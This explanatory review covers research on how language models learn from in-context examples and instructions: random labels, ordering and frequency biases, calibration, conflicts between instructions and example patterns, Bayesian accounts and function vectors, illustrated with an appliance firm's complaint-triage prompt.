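The left side is the probability of answer y to a new case x, given the examples as input-label pairs. The right side is the probability of y when the model has the same inputs and labels but not which label goes with which input. One theory describes this kind of recognition as Bayesian inference about which known task the prompt contains.

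Pan and colleagues measured recognition with random labels. To measure learning, they removed every description of the task and used numbers as labels, reassigning the numbers for each prompt because "0" tends to suggest something negative. They ran both tests, and a third with the correct labels, on 16 classification datasets and three families of models with 350 million to 175 billion weights.

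With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as the models got larger or received more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With numbers as labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with ordinary labels. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, also improved but still did worse with numbers than with ordinary labels.

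This is good evidence that models have two abilities that develop differently. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during training, and that models with stronger competition between them do worse with examples.

However, the number test may overstate how much the models learn. A model could recognise film reviews, sort them into good and bad as it already knew how to do, and learn only that "1" means good. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might be an advanced form of recognition. To show that a model can learn a new distinction, researchers need a task in which both the classes and their names are new.

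### A task the models could not have seen

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested whether models could tell which of two of the paper's researchers had written each message in their private conversations. Llama 2 models did significantly better than chance, and they improved with more examples and with size. The models may have known from training what authorship tests are, but because the messages were private, they must have used the labelled examples to learn how the two writers differ.

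The researchers also repeated the random-label test on nine familiar tasks, with models of up to 70 billion weights and as many examples as would fit in the prompt. They recorded both accuracy and log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. Log likelihood can reveal changes that accuracy misses, such as a fall in a model's confidence in the right answer from 95% to 60%.

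Random labels nearly always reduced the log probability of the right answer wherever the model could do the task at all. For the largest Llama 2 model, it fell on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.51 on film reviews, equivalent to cutting the probability of the right answer by about 40%, but only 0.04, or about 4%, on one paraphrase dataset. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect partly because they measured only final answers, and partly because they used 16 examples and mostly small models. Random labels do more harm in longer prompts and in larger models.

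But when the labels contradicted what a model would otherwise predict, its performance levelled off before it fully adopted the new rule, however many examples the prompt contained. Extra instructions helped, but none that the team tried solved the problem. When the rule changed partway through the prompt, models also relied more on the examples nearest to the new case, whereas an ideal learner would treat all the examples as equally good evidence.

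### Formal puzzles and one bad example

Many of the tasks in these experiments were popular datasets that may have been in the models' training data. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025, revised 2026) avoided them by generating nine kinds of formal puzzle. In one, the model had to decide whether a string contained "abcabb". Others involved mazes, paths through networks and a vending machine. Four models, including GPT-4o, each made 1.89 million predictions in the main tests, with 0 to 100 examples in the prompt.

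Accuracy rose with more examples and on average peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the usual handful. To test how much the instructions mattered, de Wynter replaced them with random words. Accuracy started low, in some cases at zero, but with enough examples it roughly matched the accuracy of ordinary prompts. When a prompt contains dozens of examples of a new task, a model can apparently rely mostly on the examples.

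The models' accuracy fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, especially if the examples included reasoning steps. It also varied widely between related puzzles. The best prompts averaged 94% on finding the string but 61% on checking whether one string was the reverse of another. On half the tasks, simpler methods such as decision trees beat the language models' average. De Wynter concludes that the models do learn from examples, but weakly, because they pick up statistical regularities in the prompt that may not hold elsewhere.

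GPT-4o did as well or better on average when all its examples had the answer "no". Those labels were correct, so this result shows the effect of the mix of labels and isn't evidence that their accuracy matters little. De Wynter also tried random labels, but randomised the answers in the test set as well, so we can't tell how much bad labels would hurt performance on the original puzzles.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested wrong labels on new rules more directly. In one of their tasks, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. One prompt gave these four examples and then asked for 6 ? 3:

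| Example | Answer given |
|---|---|
| 8 ? 6 | 14 |
| 3 ? 5 | 8 |
| 7 ? 2 | 5 |
| 9 ? 4 | 13 |

The third example fits only subtraction, while three others fit addition. In the other task, the model had to learn invented words for colours, such as "zandolex" for purple, from examples, one of which gave the wrong colour.

The researchers used four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights. With no examples, the models scored 32 to 42% on the arithmetic task, close to chance for three possible operations, and at most 8% on the invented words. Four correct examples raised the scores to between 82 and 99%. The models clearly depended on the examples, which the researchers could then corrupt one at a time.

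One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Models still lost accuracy when the prompt also included seven correct examples. By comparison, GPT-J lost less than 10 points in Min and colleagues' experiment when all 16 labels were wrong.

When the wrong example made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one in the arithmetic task, 81% of the new answers used the operation in that example. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operations would have used it about half the time. The Qwen3 models made these errors even though they reasoned at length before answering and had a chance to check their work.

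Jiao and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to detect each operation from the activity in the models' layers, which process the prompt in sequence. The classifiers could detect both the right and the wrong operation in the early and middle layers, but the models settled on an answer only near the last layer. The team also identified attention heads, the components that bring information from one part of the prompt to another, that seemed responsible for the errors. Switching off between five and ten of these heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads reduced it. The improvement for Qwen3-4B was never more than about 2%, so these heads explain only part of the problem.

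### Familiar tasks and new rules

Min and colleagues' result still holds for the kind of task they used. A model that can already tell praise from criticism can still do so when a few labels are wrong. But later results contradict their broader suggestion that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt. Llama 2 learned to tell two strangers' messages apart, and the small models in the 2026 study learned invented words from four examples. Correct labels matter most when the model can learn the rule only from them.

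Correct labels matter more for some of the firm's complaints than for others. Even with shuffled labels, a capable model would probably put thawing food ahead of a wrong address. But if a clerk had mistakenly marked the complaint about the late hose "routine", the prompt would no longer show that the firm gives priority to customers who write twice. If the firm called its two classes "A" and "B" and gave no instruction, the model would depend entirely on the labels to learn what the classes meant.

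The firm could find out how much the model learns from the examples by shuffling their labels and running the test again. It should measure accuracy separately on complaints from repeat customers, because there may be too few of them to affect the overall score. If that accuracy stays the same, the model is probably not getting the clerks' custom from the examples.

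## How do examples shape the output, and what if they contradict the instruction?

Examples affect which answers a model tends to give and how often it is right. Even when every label is correct, a model may favour the labels that appear most often or nearest the end of the prompt. It also tends to copy the length and style of the examples. If the examples show one pattern and the instruction asks for another, many models follow the examples.

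### Frequent and recent labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 models a few labelled film reviews as examples and had them classify new ones as positive or negative. With one model, changing only the order of the four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

The team traced these swings to three biases in GPT-3, which favoured labels that were common in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. The last example could outweigh the majority. When three positive reviews came before a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

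Given four solved questions of fact, the model similarly repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, when it should have done so 24.7% of the time. On a dataset with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The researchers found that drops like this occurred because the model kept repeating the only label it had seen.

The appliance firm's four complaints include two with each label, but the last one is labeled "routine". A model with these biases would probably mark too many new complaints "routine".

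Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias and then divides it out. They keep the prompt but replace the new review with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The corrected score for each label is

score(label) = p(label | new review) ÷ p(label | "N/A")

and the label with the highest score wins. Suppose that GPT-3, with the same prompt, rates a lukewarm review 58% positive:

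| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Probability for the new review | 0.580 | 0.420 |
| Corrected score | 0.939 | 1.099 |
| Corrected score, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.461 | 0.539 |

Calibration changes the review's label from positive to negative, because the model now effectively has to give "positive" a probability above 61.8% for that answer to be chosen. With another prompt, the best cut-off was 68%, which gave 94% accuracy. GPT-3 could therefore tell good reviews from bad ones, but it was biased towards "positive". Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made results more consistent across prompts.

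### The order of the examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four example film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. A good order for one model could be bad for another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next size down. Adding examples raised accuracy but left large differences between orders.

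Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Calibration raised accuracy here too, but the results still varied a lot with the order. Lu and colleagues looked for better orders without using more labelled data. They had the model write new inputs, then chose the orders that made it divide those inputs most evenly between the labels. This gave a 13% relative improvement in accuracy across 11 datasets.

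Both remedies aim for an even split between answers, which may not suit the firm. If only one complaint in twenty is urgent, an example order that makes the model answer "urgent" half the time is a bad choice.

The order of examples still matters, but recent models seem less sensitive to it. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points across orders and about 2.3 across sets. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was slightly more sensitive to the order than to the choice of examples. The best order for one maths dataset did no better than average on another, so a developer can't just reuse an order that worked elsewhere.

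An uneven mix of labels can also mislead a model that marks other models' answers. Such models already tend to be lenient, according to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026). Examples with mostly favourable verdicts made them accept far more answers, while examples equally skewed towards rejection left their verdicts close to those of human markers.

### Repeated phrases

Some of these biases may come from a more basic tendency to repeat. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) filled a prompt with copies of the sentence "Answer is A". The probability that LLaMA-7B would write "A" after the next "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating strings of random words had the same effect. Even when only two words stayed the same from one copy to the next, the earlier word made the later one more likely, especially if they were next to each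 other.

Yan and colleagues think models learn this in training. They counted words in English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again.

Repetition helps a model keep to the right format. The researchers gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice examples with the text of the questions and options hidden. The model still answered with one of the four letters, but did so much less reliably when they also replaced the option letters and the word "Answer:". This may partly explain why Min and colleagues' models still benefited from examples with random labels, and why Cheng and colleagues' models used examples to learn where to put the answer.

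But repetition can also teach a model rules that nobody intended. Yan and colleagues rearranged the options so that D was the right answer in all five examples. Accuracy then rose from 59.5% to 77.2% on new questions where the answer was D, but fell from 64.4% to 58.1% on other questions.

Even a polite phrase had an effect. The team added a phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice" to an example only when its answer was D, then added it to every test question. One example raised accuracy on the D questions by 14 points with the phrase, compared with 7 without it. If the firm's urgent complaints all happened to begin with "Dear Sir", the model might treat that greeting as a sign of urgency.

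### Examples of maths the model never learned

A model can copy the style of a solution without being able to do the maths. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on text filtered to exclude anything American schools teach after fifth grade, when pupils are about 11. Because they knew what the model had read, they could test whether examples gave it abilities it hadn't gained in training.

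They wrote three solved problems for each topic and presented them in three styles:

| Prompt | Accuracy up to fifth grade | Accuracy beyond fifth grade | Average length of answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 |
| Solutions in full sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 |

When the examples were shorter, the model's answers became shorter and less accurate, presumably because the model needed to write out its steps. Full sentences helped slightly with the easier problems but not with the harder ones. Written explanations, including one that divided 3,432 by 12 step by step, changed neither the model's answers nor its accuracy.

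The paper doesn't make clear whether the harder problems came with examples of the same kind. An appendix describes handwritten solutions only for topics up to fifth grade. If the model saw only these, it's not surprising that it didn't learn more advanced maths from them. But some of the written explanations covered later topics, and they didn't help either. Larger models may also be better at learning from a prompt.

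The result is consistent with the earlier evidence that small models can learn an invented word from four examples. The word is a single new fact, which the model can use with skills it already has. Algebra depends on many skills, and three examples are unlikely to teach them all.

### Which parts of an instruction matter?

Models may also ignore much of a written instruction. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) used several hundred tasks, each with a written definition and two examples. They sorted the content of the definitions by what it described, deleted one kind at a time, and retrained the models on the rest. The table gives scores for two models, one with 770 million weights and one with 3 billion. A higher score means the model's answers overlapped more with the reference answers.

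| Task definition | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Without additional details about input and output | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Without the labels and their meanings | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| No definition | 43.6 | 44.3 |

Removing the description of the input from the task definition did little harm, but removing the labels made the models perform about as badly as they did with no definition at all. The list of possible labels mattered most when those labels had not appeared in training. When they had, their meanings mattered more, perhaps because the same word had meant something different in another task.

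The researchers then shortened the definitions without retraining the models, deleting one phrase at a time as long as the score didn't fall. For T5-XL, this removed about 60% of the text, and the score on new cases rose from 50.3 to 53.1. The remaining text was often not a grammatical sentence.

Deleting 60% of the instructions for a current model may not be safe, because the larger of these two small models already made more use of details. Every prompt also included two examples that showed what an input looked like, so a description of the input may have been redundant. A prompt without examples might need one. The result suggests that the most useful thing the firm could add to its instruction is a fuller explanation of what "urgent" means.

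### An instruction against a pattern

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests instructions directly against examples. A conversation opens with an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". Next come between 1 and 50 questions with answers the researchers wrote in advance, all of them "EU", which look like the model's own earlier replies. The researchers then ask a new question and check whether the model follows the instruction or the pattern.

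They tested 13 models with 12 different numbers of inserted answers. In five versions of the test, both the instruction and the pattern used a fixed word or phrase. In eight others, the answers varied. The instruction might ask for translations into Russian while the inserted answers were in French, or ask for a casual tone while the answers were formal. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all the numbers of inserted answers.

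| Model | Fixed answers | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

With fixed answers, more than half of the models followed the instruction at most half the time by the third inserted answer. Scores on GPQA's science questions did not predict which models would resist the pattern. The researchers could not explain why the two Llama models did so well.

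Most models followed the instruction more often when it called for varied answers. Camassa and Shiller ran two more tests on three of the models to find out why. In one, the model had to label each question "science" or "humanities", while the inserted answers all said "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals, while the inserted answers were about geography, or the reverse. The models followed the instruction 43% of the time in the labelling test, and 57% and 69% in the two versions of the writing test. Having to think about the question therefore seemed to help less than giving varied answers.

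However, the varied answers were also longer, so the tests don't show whether variety or length helped. Llama 3.3 did worse with the varied answers than with single-word ones. The labelling test is the most relevant to the firm, because the firm's model also has to answer with one word from a short list.

The content of the instruction also affected how often models followed it. They followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, but one to say "I hate being helpful" only 18% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between instructions that agreed with its training and ones that conflicted with it was 81 points.

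Reasoning before answering helped both models tested with it. With fixed answers, GPT-5.2 went from 17% (10% in another table in the paper) to 64%, and Hermes-4 went from 2% to 68%. With varied answers, GPT-5.2 reached 92%. But reasoning did not always lead to the right output. In one case, Hermes-4 noticed the conflict, decided to answer "USA" and then wrote "EU". In another, it reasoned that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, because all the earlier translations were in French.

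The second line of reasoning has some merit, since a person who kept receiving French translations and asked for more without complaining might want French. Some of the answers scored as failures may be reasonable guesses about an odd conversation. When the researchers explained in the instruction that they had written the earlier answers themselves, five of six models followed the instruction more often. Gemma-3 12B improved from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, though this comparison used fewer trials.

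Asking a model what it will do is not a reliable way to find out. When asked just before the final question, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but it followed it 93% of the time.

Unlike an ordinary few-shot prompt, this set-up makes the inserted answers look like the model's own replies rather than examples from a user. It also gives the instruction only at the start, so the instruction gets further from the final question as the number of answers grows. Repeating the instruction at the end might give better results.

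### A rule against a single sentence

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, found that one sentence can be enough to undo a rule. They told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray …". The rule raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

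Next, they put a sentence between the rule and the test, without saying what it was for. They tried this with 870 ordered pairs of words. The effect depended on how the sentence fitted the rule:

| Rule | Sentence that follows | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs. | almost none |
| Interpret "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs. | reversed |
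| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs. | reversed |
| Interpret "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs. | weakened |

The sentences had little effect when there was no rule, so the model was not just repeating a word it had recently seen. The second row is the most worrying for prompt writers, because "The mouse eats crumbs" is a normal sentence, and they could easily include one like it without noticing that it conflicts with the rule.

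This evidence comes from one fairly small model, which had no chance to reason. The rule also covered how to interpret a word, while the test measured which word the model would write. A model could read "letter" as "mouse" and still write "mouse".

### Prompts that contain both

Carelessly chosen examples can therefore overrule a clear instruction. This sometimes helps, as it did on Wan and colleagues' sarcasm task, but those researchers had picked their examples by testing them. A developer who pastes in whatever examples are at hand can't be sure they will help.

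Suppose the firm decides that damage to a new appliance counts as urgent. It adds this rule to the instruction but leaves in the old example of the scratched door, labelled "routine". The prompt now contains a rule and an example that contradicts it, and the model may well follow the example. The firm should relabel or remove the example and test the prompt on new complaints about damage. It should also count how often the model gives each label, since a model that has begun to label too many complaints "routine" could still score well if most complaints are routine.

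## Do examples and instructions work on the model in the same way?

In theory, examples and instructions can do the same job, because both give the model evidence about which task it faces. They seem to work partly through different components inside the model, although the evidence for this comes from small models and simple tasks.

### Inferring a hidden task

GPT-3 can learn from examples in a prompt, even though nobody trained it to do so and a list of examples looks unlike most of its training text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason. Its example prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". In training, a model predicts better if it can work out what kind of document it is reading. In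 a short biography, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. A list of names and nationalities likewise leads the model to expect a nationality after the next name.

On this account, the model doesn't have to settle on one task. It averages over the candidates:

p(y | prompt) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) × p(t | prompt)

Here x is the new case, y is a possible answer and t is a candidate task. The first term on the right is the probability of y if t were the task. The second is the probability that t is the task, given the whole prompt. The sign Σₜ means adding up the results for every candidate. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, which also covers a continuous range of tasks.) If the examples are independent of one another, Bayes' rule gives the second term:

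p(t | prompt) ∝ p(t) × p(e₁ | t) × … × p(eₖ | t)

The first term, p(t), is the model's prior for the task, and each further term is the probability of seeing that example if t were the task. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Few-shot prompts join separate examples, so "German" may be followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", which rarely happens in ordinary text. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model still makes the best possible predictions if each example reveals more about the task than these odd joins obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training text perfectly and that the task occurred in that text. Longer examples also help, because the inputs, like the labels, carry information about the task. This may be one reason random labels often do little harm.

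### The firm's habit in numbers

Suppose a model considers only two rules for the appliance firm's complaints. The usual convention is that a complaint is urgent if waiting would do damage. The firm's habit also gives priority to customers who have had to write twice. Let the prior be 0.95 for the convention and 0.05 for the habit, and suppose that where the two disagree, the clerks' label fits the right rule 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

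The odds that the habit, rather than the convention, is the right rule start at 1 to 19. A label that fits only the habit has probability 0.9 if the habit is right and 0.1 if the convention is, so each such example multiplies the odds by nine. The odds are 9 to 19 after one example, 81 to 19 after two and 729 to 19 after three.

| Examples that fit only the habit | Probability of the habit | Probability of "urgent" for another repeat complaint |
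|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The last column is for a complaint that would be routine if the customer had not written before. Its values come from the first formula. After one example, the value is 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.36.

The two rules give different labels to only one of the firm's four complaints, the one about the late hose. The model would therefore probably still label the next polite reminder "routine". Fifty more complaints about thawing freezers would not change that, because they are urgent under both rules.

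Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) make the same point with cities in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", while Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fit only "largest city". In one of their experiments, two Qwen3 models had to name the sport associated with a country. The models scored 16% and 20% when given eight examples that several rules could explain, and 56% and 60% when the eight examples pointed to one rule.

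Random labels have no consistent effect. When the rules disagree on a complaint, a random label is equally likely to multiply the habit's odds by nine or divide them by nine. On average these changes cancel out and leave the prior in place, but a short list can still mislead by chance. For example, two random labels will both fit the habit a quarter of the time, which would raise its probability to 0.81.

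### Adding an instruction

An instruction multiplies the product by p(i | t), the probability of that instruction if t were the task. The firm's current instruction is only that urgent complaints need an answer today, which is about equally likely under either rule and so doesn't change the odds. A sentence such as "Customers who have written before go first" is far more likely under the clerks' habit. If it were 729 times as likely, it would shift the odds as much as three well-chosen examples. But someone has to be able to write that sentence, and the clerks have never put their habit into words.

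In Tong and colleagues' analysis, an instruction counts as evidence only once, even if the prompt repeats it word for word, while new examples keep adding evidence. This may help explain why a few contrary answers could outweigh a clear instruction in Camassa and Shiller's tests. If an instruction multiplied the odds of the usual convention over the habit by 81, two more examples that separate the two would cancel it.

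Tong and colleagues also gave the larger Qwen3 model up to 50 examples of addition in which "×" stood for plus. At first, each new example strongly changed the model's confidence in the correct answer to a fixed question, but the changes gradually shrank. When the sign varied between "×", "/" and "−", the changes stayed erratic. A prompt writer may therefore be able to use a word in an unusual sense if the usage is consistent and the examples make the meaning clear.

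Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a description as a prior and measure its value in examples. In their main case, five hidden numbers determine how inputs turn into an output, and the description approximates all five. For an ideal predictor, a very precise description that is certain to be about the right task is worth about 106 examples.

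If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to some other task, its value falls to 4.7 examples. Making it more precise hardly helps, because nothing else in the prompt shows whether it applies. When the prompt also contains 100 examples, the description is worth another 83.5 examples, because those already in the prompt provide evidence of whether it applies. A firm that isn't sure its written rules are up to date has good reason to include some recent cases with them.

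### Where real models depart from the theory

Real models are sensitive to the order of examples, which they should not be if they treat each example as independent evidence, since multiplying the same probabilities gives the same result in any order. Even the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text were sensitive to order. Reordering the same four examples changed their accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Jiao and colleagues' models also lost accuracy when they saw one wrong example alongside seven correct ones, although one wrong example among many should have little effect on accuracy if the examples are independent evidence.

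Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a more basic requirement. When a Bayesian predictor extends its data with cases drawn from its own predictions, its forecasts may change in any single run but should stay the same on average. The models they tested violated this condition, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink as it should with more data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

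The theory still works as an approximation if later examples count for less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 questions with answers typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist's. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. They describe the change in odds as

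log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of the first example and α controls how quickly later ones lose weight. In the simple theory α is 0, so every example counts equally. If α were 0.5, four examples would count as two, and the habit's probability after four separating complaints would be 0.81 instead of 0.997.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. The formula also worked for a task in which "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many prompts, which can hide the effects of single bad examples and of the order of examples. It therefore predicts how many examples a model typically needs better than it predicts what the model will do with a particular prompt.

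New tasks are harder for the theory to explain. A task with a prior of zero stays at zero no matter how many examples support it, and Xie and colleagues' small models failed on tasks absent from their training. Yet Llama 2 learned to tell two strangers' private messages apart. Perhaps a large model's candidate tasks include very general ones, such as finding whatever separates two labels. That would explain the result but make the theory hard to refute, since nobody can list a real model's candidate tasks.

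Nguyen and colleagues tested written descriptions by asking six models to estimate a hidden average from a few noisy numbers and a sentence giving the likely value and how precise it was. For an ideal predictor, the most precise of these sentences is as useful as about 35 extra numbers. None of the five models tested without reasoning got even a third of that benefit. With reasoning, four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted nearly as well as the ideal predictor.

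The models without reasoning tended to give the listed numbers too much weight and the description too little. This fits Camassa and Shiller's finding that reasoning helped models follow an instruction that conflicted with a pattern. However, a reasoning model may simply recognise a statistics problem and calculate the weighted average. Its success shows that it can apply the formula when the prompt states the precision as a number, which ordinary instructions don't do.

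### Finding a task inside the model

The Bayesian account describes what goes into a model and what comes out, but leaves open how the model stores its guess about the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a single vector, or list of numbers, can carry much of it. They began by looking for the attention heads that pass this guess along. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, their method works as follows:

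1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of the task. Record what each head outputs at the end of the prompt, and average the results for each head.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that the examples no longer show the task and the model usually fails.
3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.
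4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, the researchers kept 10 of 448.
5. Add together those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.

The effect measured in step 3 is

effect = p(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

The team tested the vector by adding it to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers. They tried this on prompts with shuffled examples and on prompts with no examples or instruction. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including translating words into French and naming capital cities. It includes only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

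| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continued 'The word "daily" means' with "every day", but with the French vector it wrote "tous les jours".

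Some of the vectors mostly favoured suitable kinds of answer. When the researchers translated the capital-city vector into the words it made most likely, they got Moscow, Bangkok, Paris and other capitals. But when they built a new vector for opposites that favoured the same top 100 words as the original, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. So besides a list of likely answers, the original must have carried something about what to do with the input.

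These results fit the idea of task recognition. The vector for capitals causes the model to use knowledge already in its weights, rather than containing every country's capital. Todd and colleagues tested simple tasks that the models could already do, so their experiments provide less evidence about how a model would store a new rule such as the clerks' habit.

### Vectors from instructions

If an instruction works in the same way as examples, the same search should find the same heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, using 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

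They first had a much larger model write instructions for each task from solved cases. For each smaller model, they kept the five instructions that worked best. As a counterpart to the shuffled labels, they needed a prompt that resembled an instruction but gave no useful information. They tried random strings of words, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. Each was about as long as the real instruction, and the model assigned it a similar probability. The rest of the method was the same, except that they always kept 20 heads.

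In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with no examples or instructions. But most of the heads differed from those the team found with examples. The table shows the four main models, with their ordinary accuracy when given ten examples or one of the five best instructions.

| Model | Ten examples | Instruction | Heads in both top 20s |
|---|---|---|---|
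| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 75.3% | 71.1% | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 79.0% | 83.3% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 82.1% | 76.7% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 84.6% | 85.1% | 4 |

The post-trained 8B model did almost equally well with examples and instructions, but only 4 of the 20 most influential attention heads were the same in both cases. That is still more overlap than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 heads from any of these models would have less than one head in common on average.

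Part of the difference may come from the method. Shuffled examples still show the format and the possible answers, so the search finds heads that help the model recover the missing link between inputs and labels. A Wikipedia passage shows neither the format nor the possible answers, so the search with instructions might also find heads that determine what kind of answer the model gives, which the search with examples would miss.

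Counting only the top 20 heads could also miss some of the overlap. The top 20 for examples had, on average, two to five times as much effect as the top 20 for instructions, which suggests that the effect is spread across more heads when the model follows an instruction.

Post-training seems to strengthen the model's use of instructions more than its use of examples. Davidson and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, from successive stages of training. Vectors from examples worked in every version, while vectors from instructions improved after the model trained on written answers and again after it trained on people's preferences. They hardly improved after the final stage of reinforcement learning. In some cases, the instruction vector from a post-trained model worked well in its base version.

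### Adding both vectors

Lampinen and colleagues suggested that different kinds of in-context learning might interfere with one another. Davidson and colleagues found little sign of this when they added both vectors at the same layer, and accuracy was usually higher than with either vector alone. The main exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because the layer they used was a poor choice for that model.

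In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so the gain doesn't prove that the two vectors carry different information. Part of the gain may come from pushing the model harder towards the task. Bigelow and colleagues' results make this plausible. When they added vectors for personality traits, the log odds of a matching answer rose in proportion to the vector's size, within limits, as if the prior had changed.

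A stronger push probably doesn't fully explain the combination's effect. Davidson and colleagues found that doubling one vector matched the combination less often when they chose the best layer for each model, when they tested the example vector without examples, and when they tested the instruction vector on shuffled examples.

This, together with the small overlap between heads, supports the idea that examples and instructions work through two partly separate routes. The routes may meet in later layers, where the shared heads tended to be and where their activity was more similar for examples and instructions. Davidson and colleagues point out that their method may have missed a common representation.

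Prompts with both examples and an instruction often do best, as they did in Wan and colleagues' comparison, but this benefit alone doesn't show how many routes there are. If there are two, one can make up for a weak signal from the other. Under the Bayesian account, combining examples and an instruction should help even with a single route, because the model gets two pieces of evidence instead of one.

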